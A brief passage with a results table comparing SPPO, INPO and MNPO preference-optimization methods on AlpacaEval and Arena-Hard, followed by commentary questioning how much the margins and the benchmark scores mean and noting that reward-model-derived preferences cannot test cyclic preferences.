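| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| MNPO | 57.3% | 52.3% |

MNPO's lead over INPO on AlpacaEval is within sampling error. Its lead on Arena-Hard is larger, but this nine-billion-parameter model also scored well above GPT-5's 41.4% on that test, so the scores may not track quality closely. The training preferences came from ArmoRM, a reward model that gives each response a score. Preferences based on such scores can't be cyclic, so the experiment doesn't test whether extra players help when preferences are cyclic.
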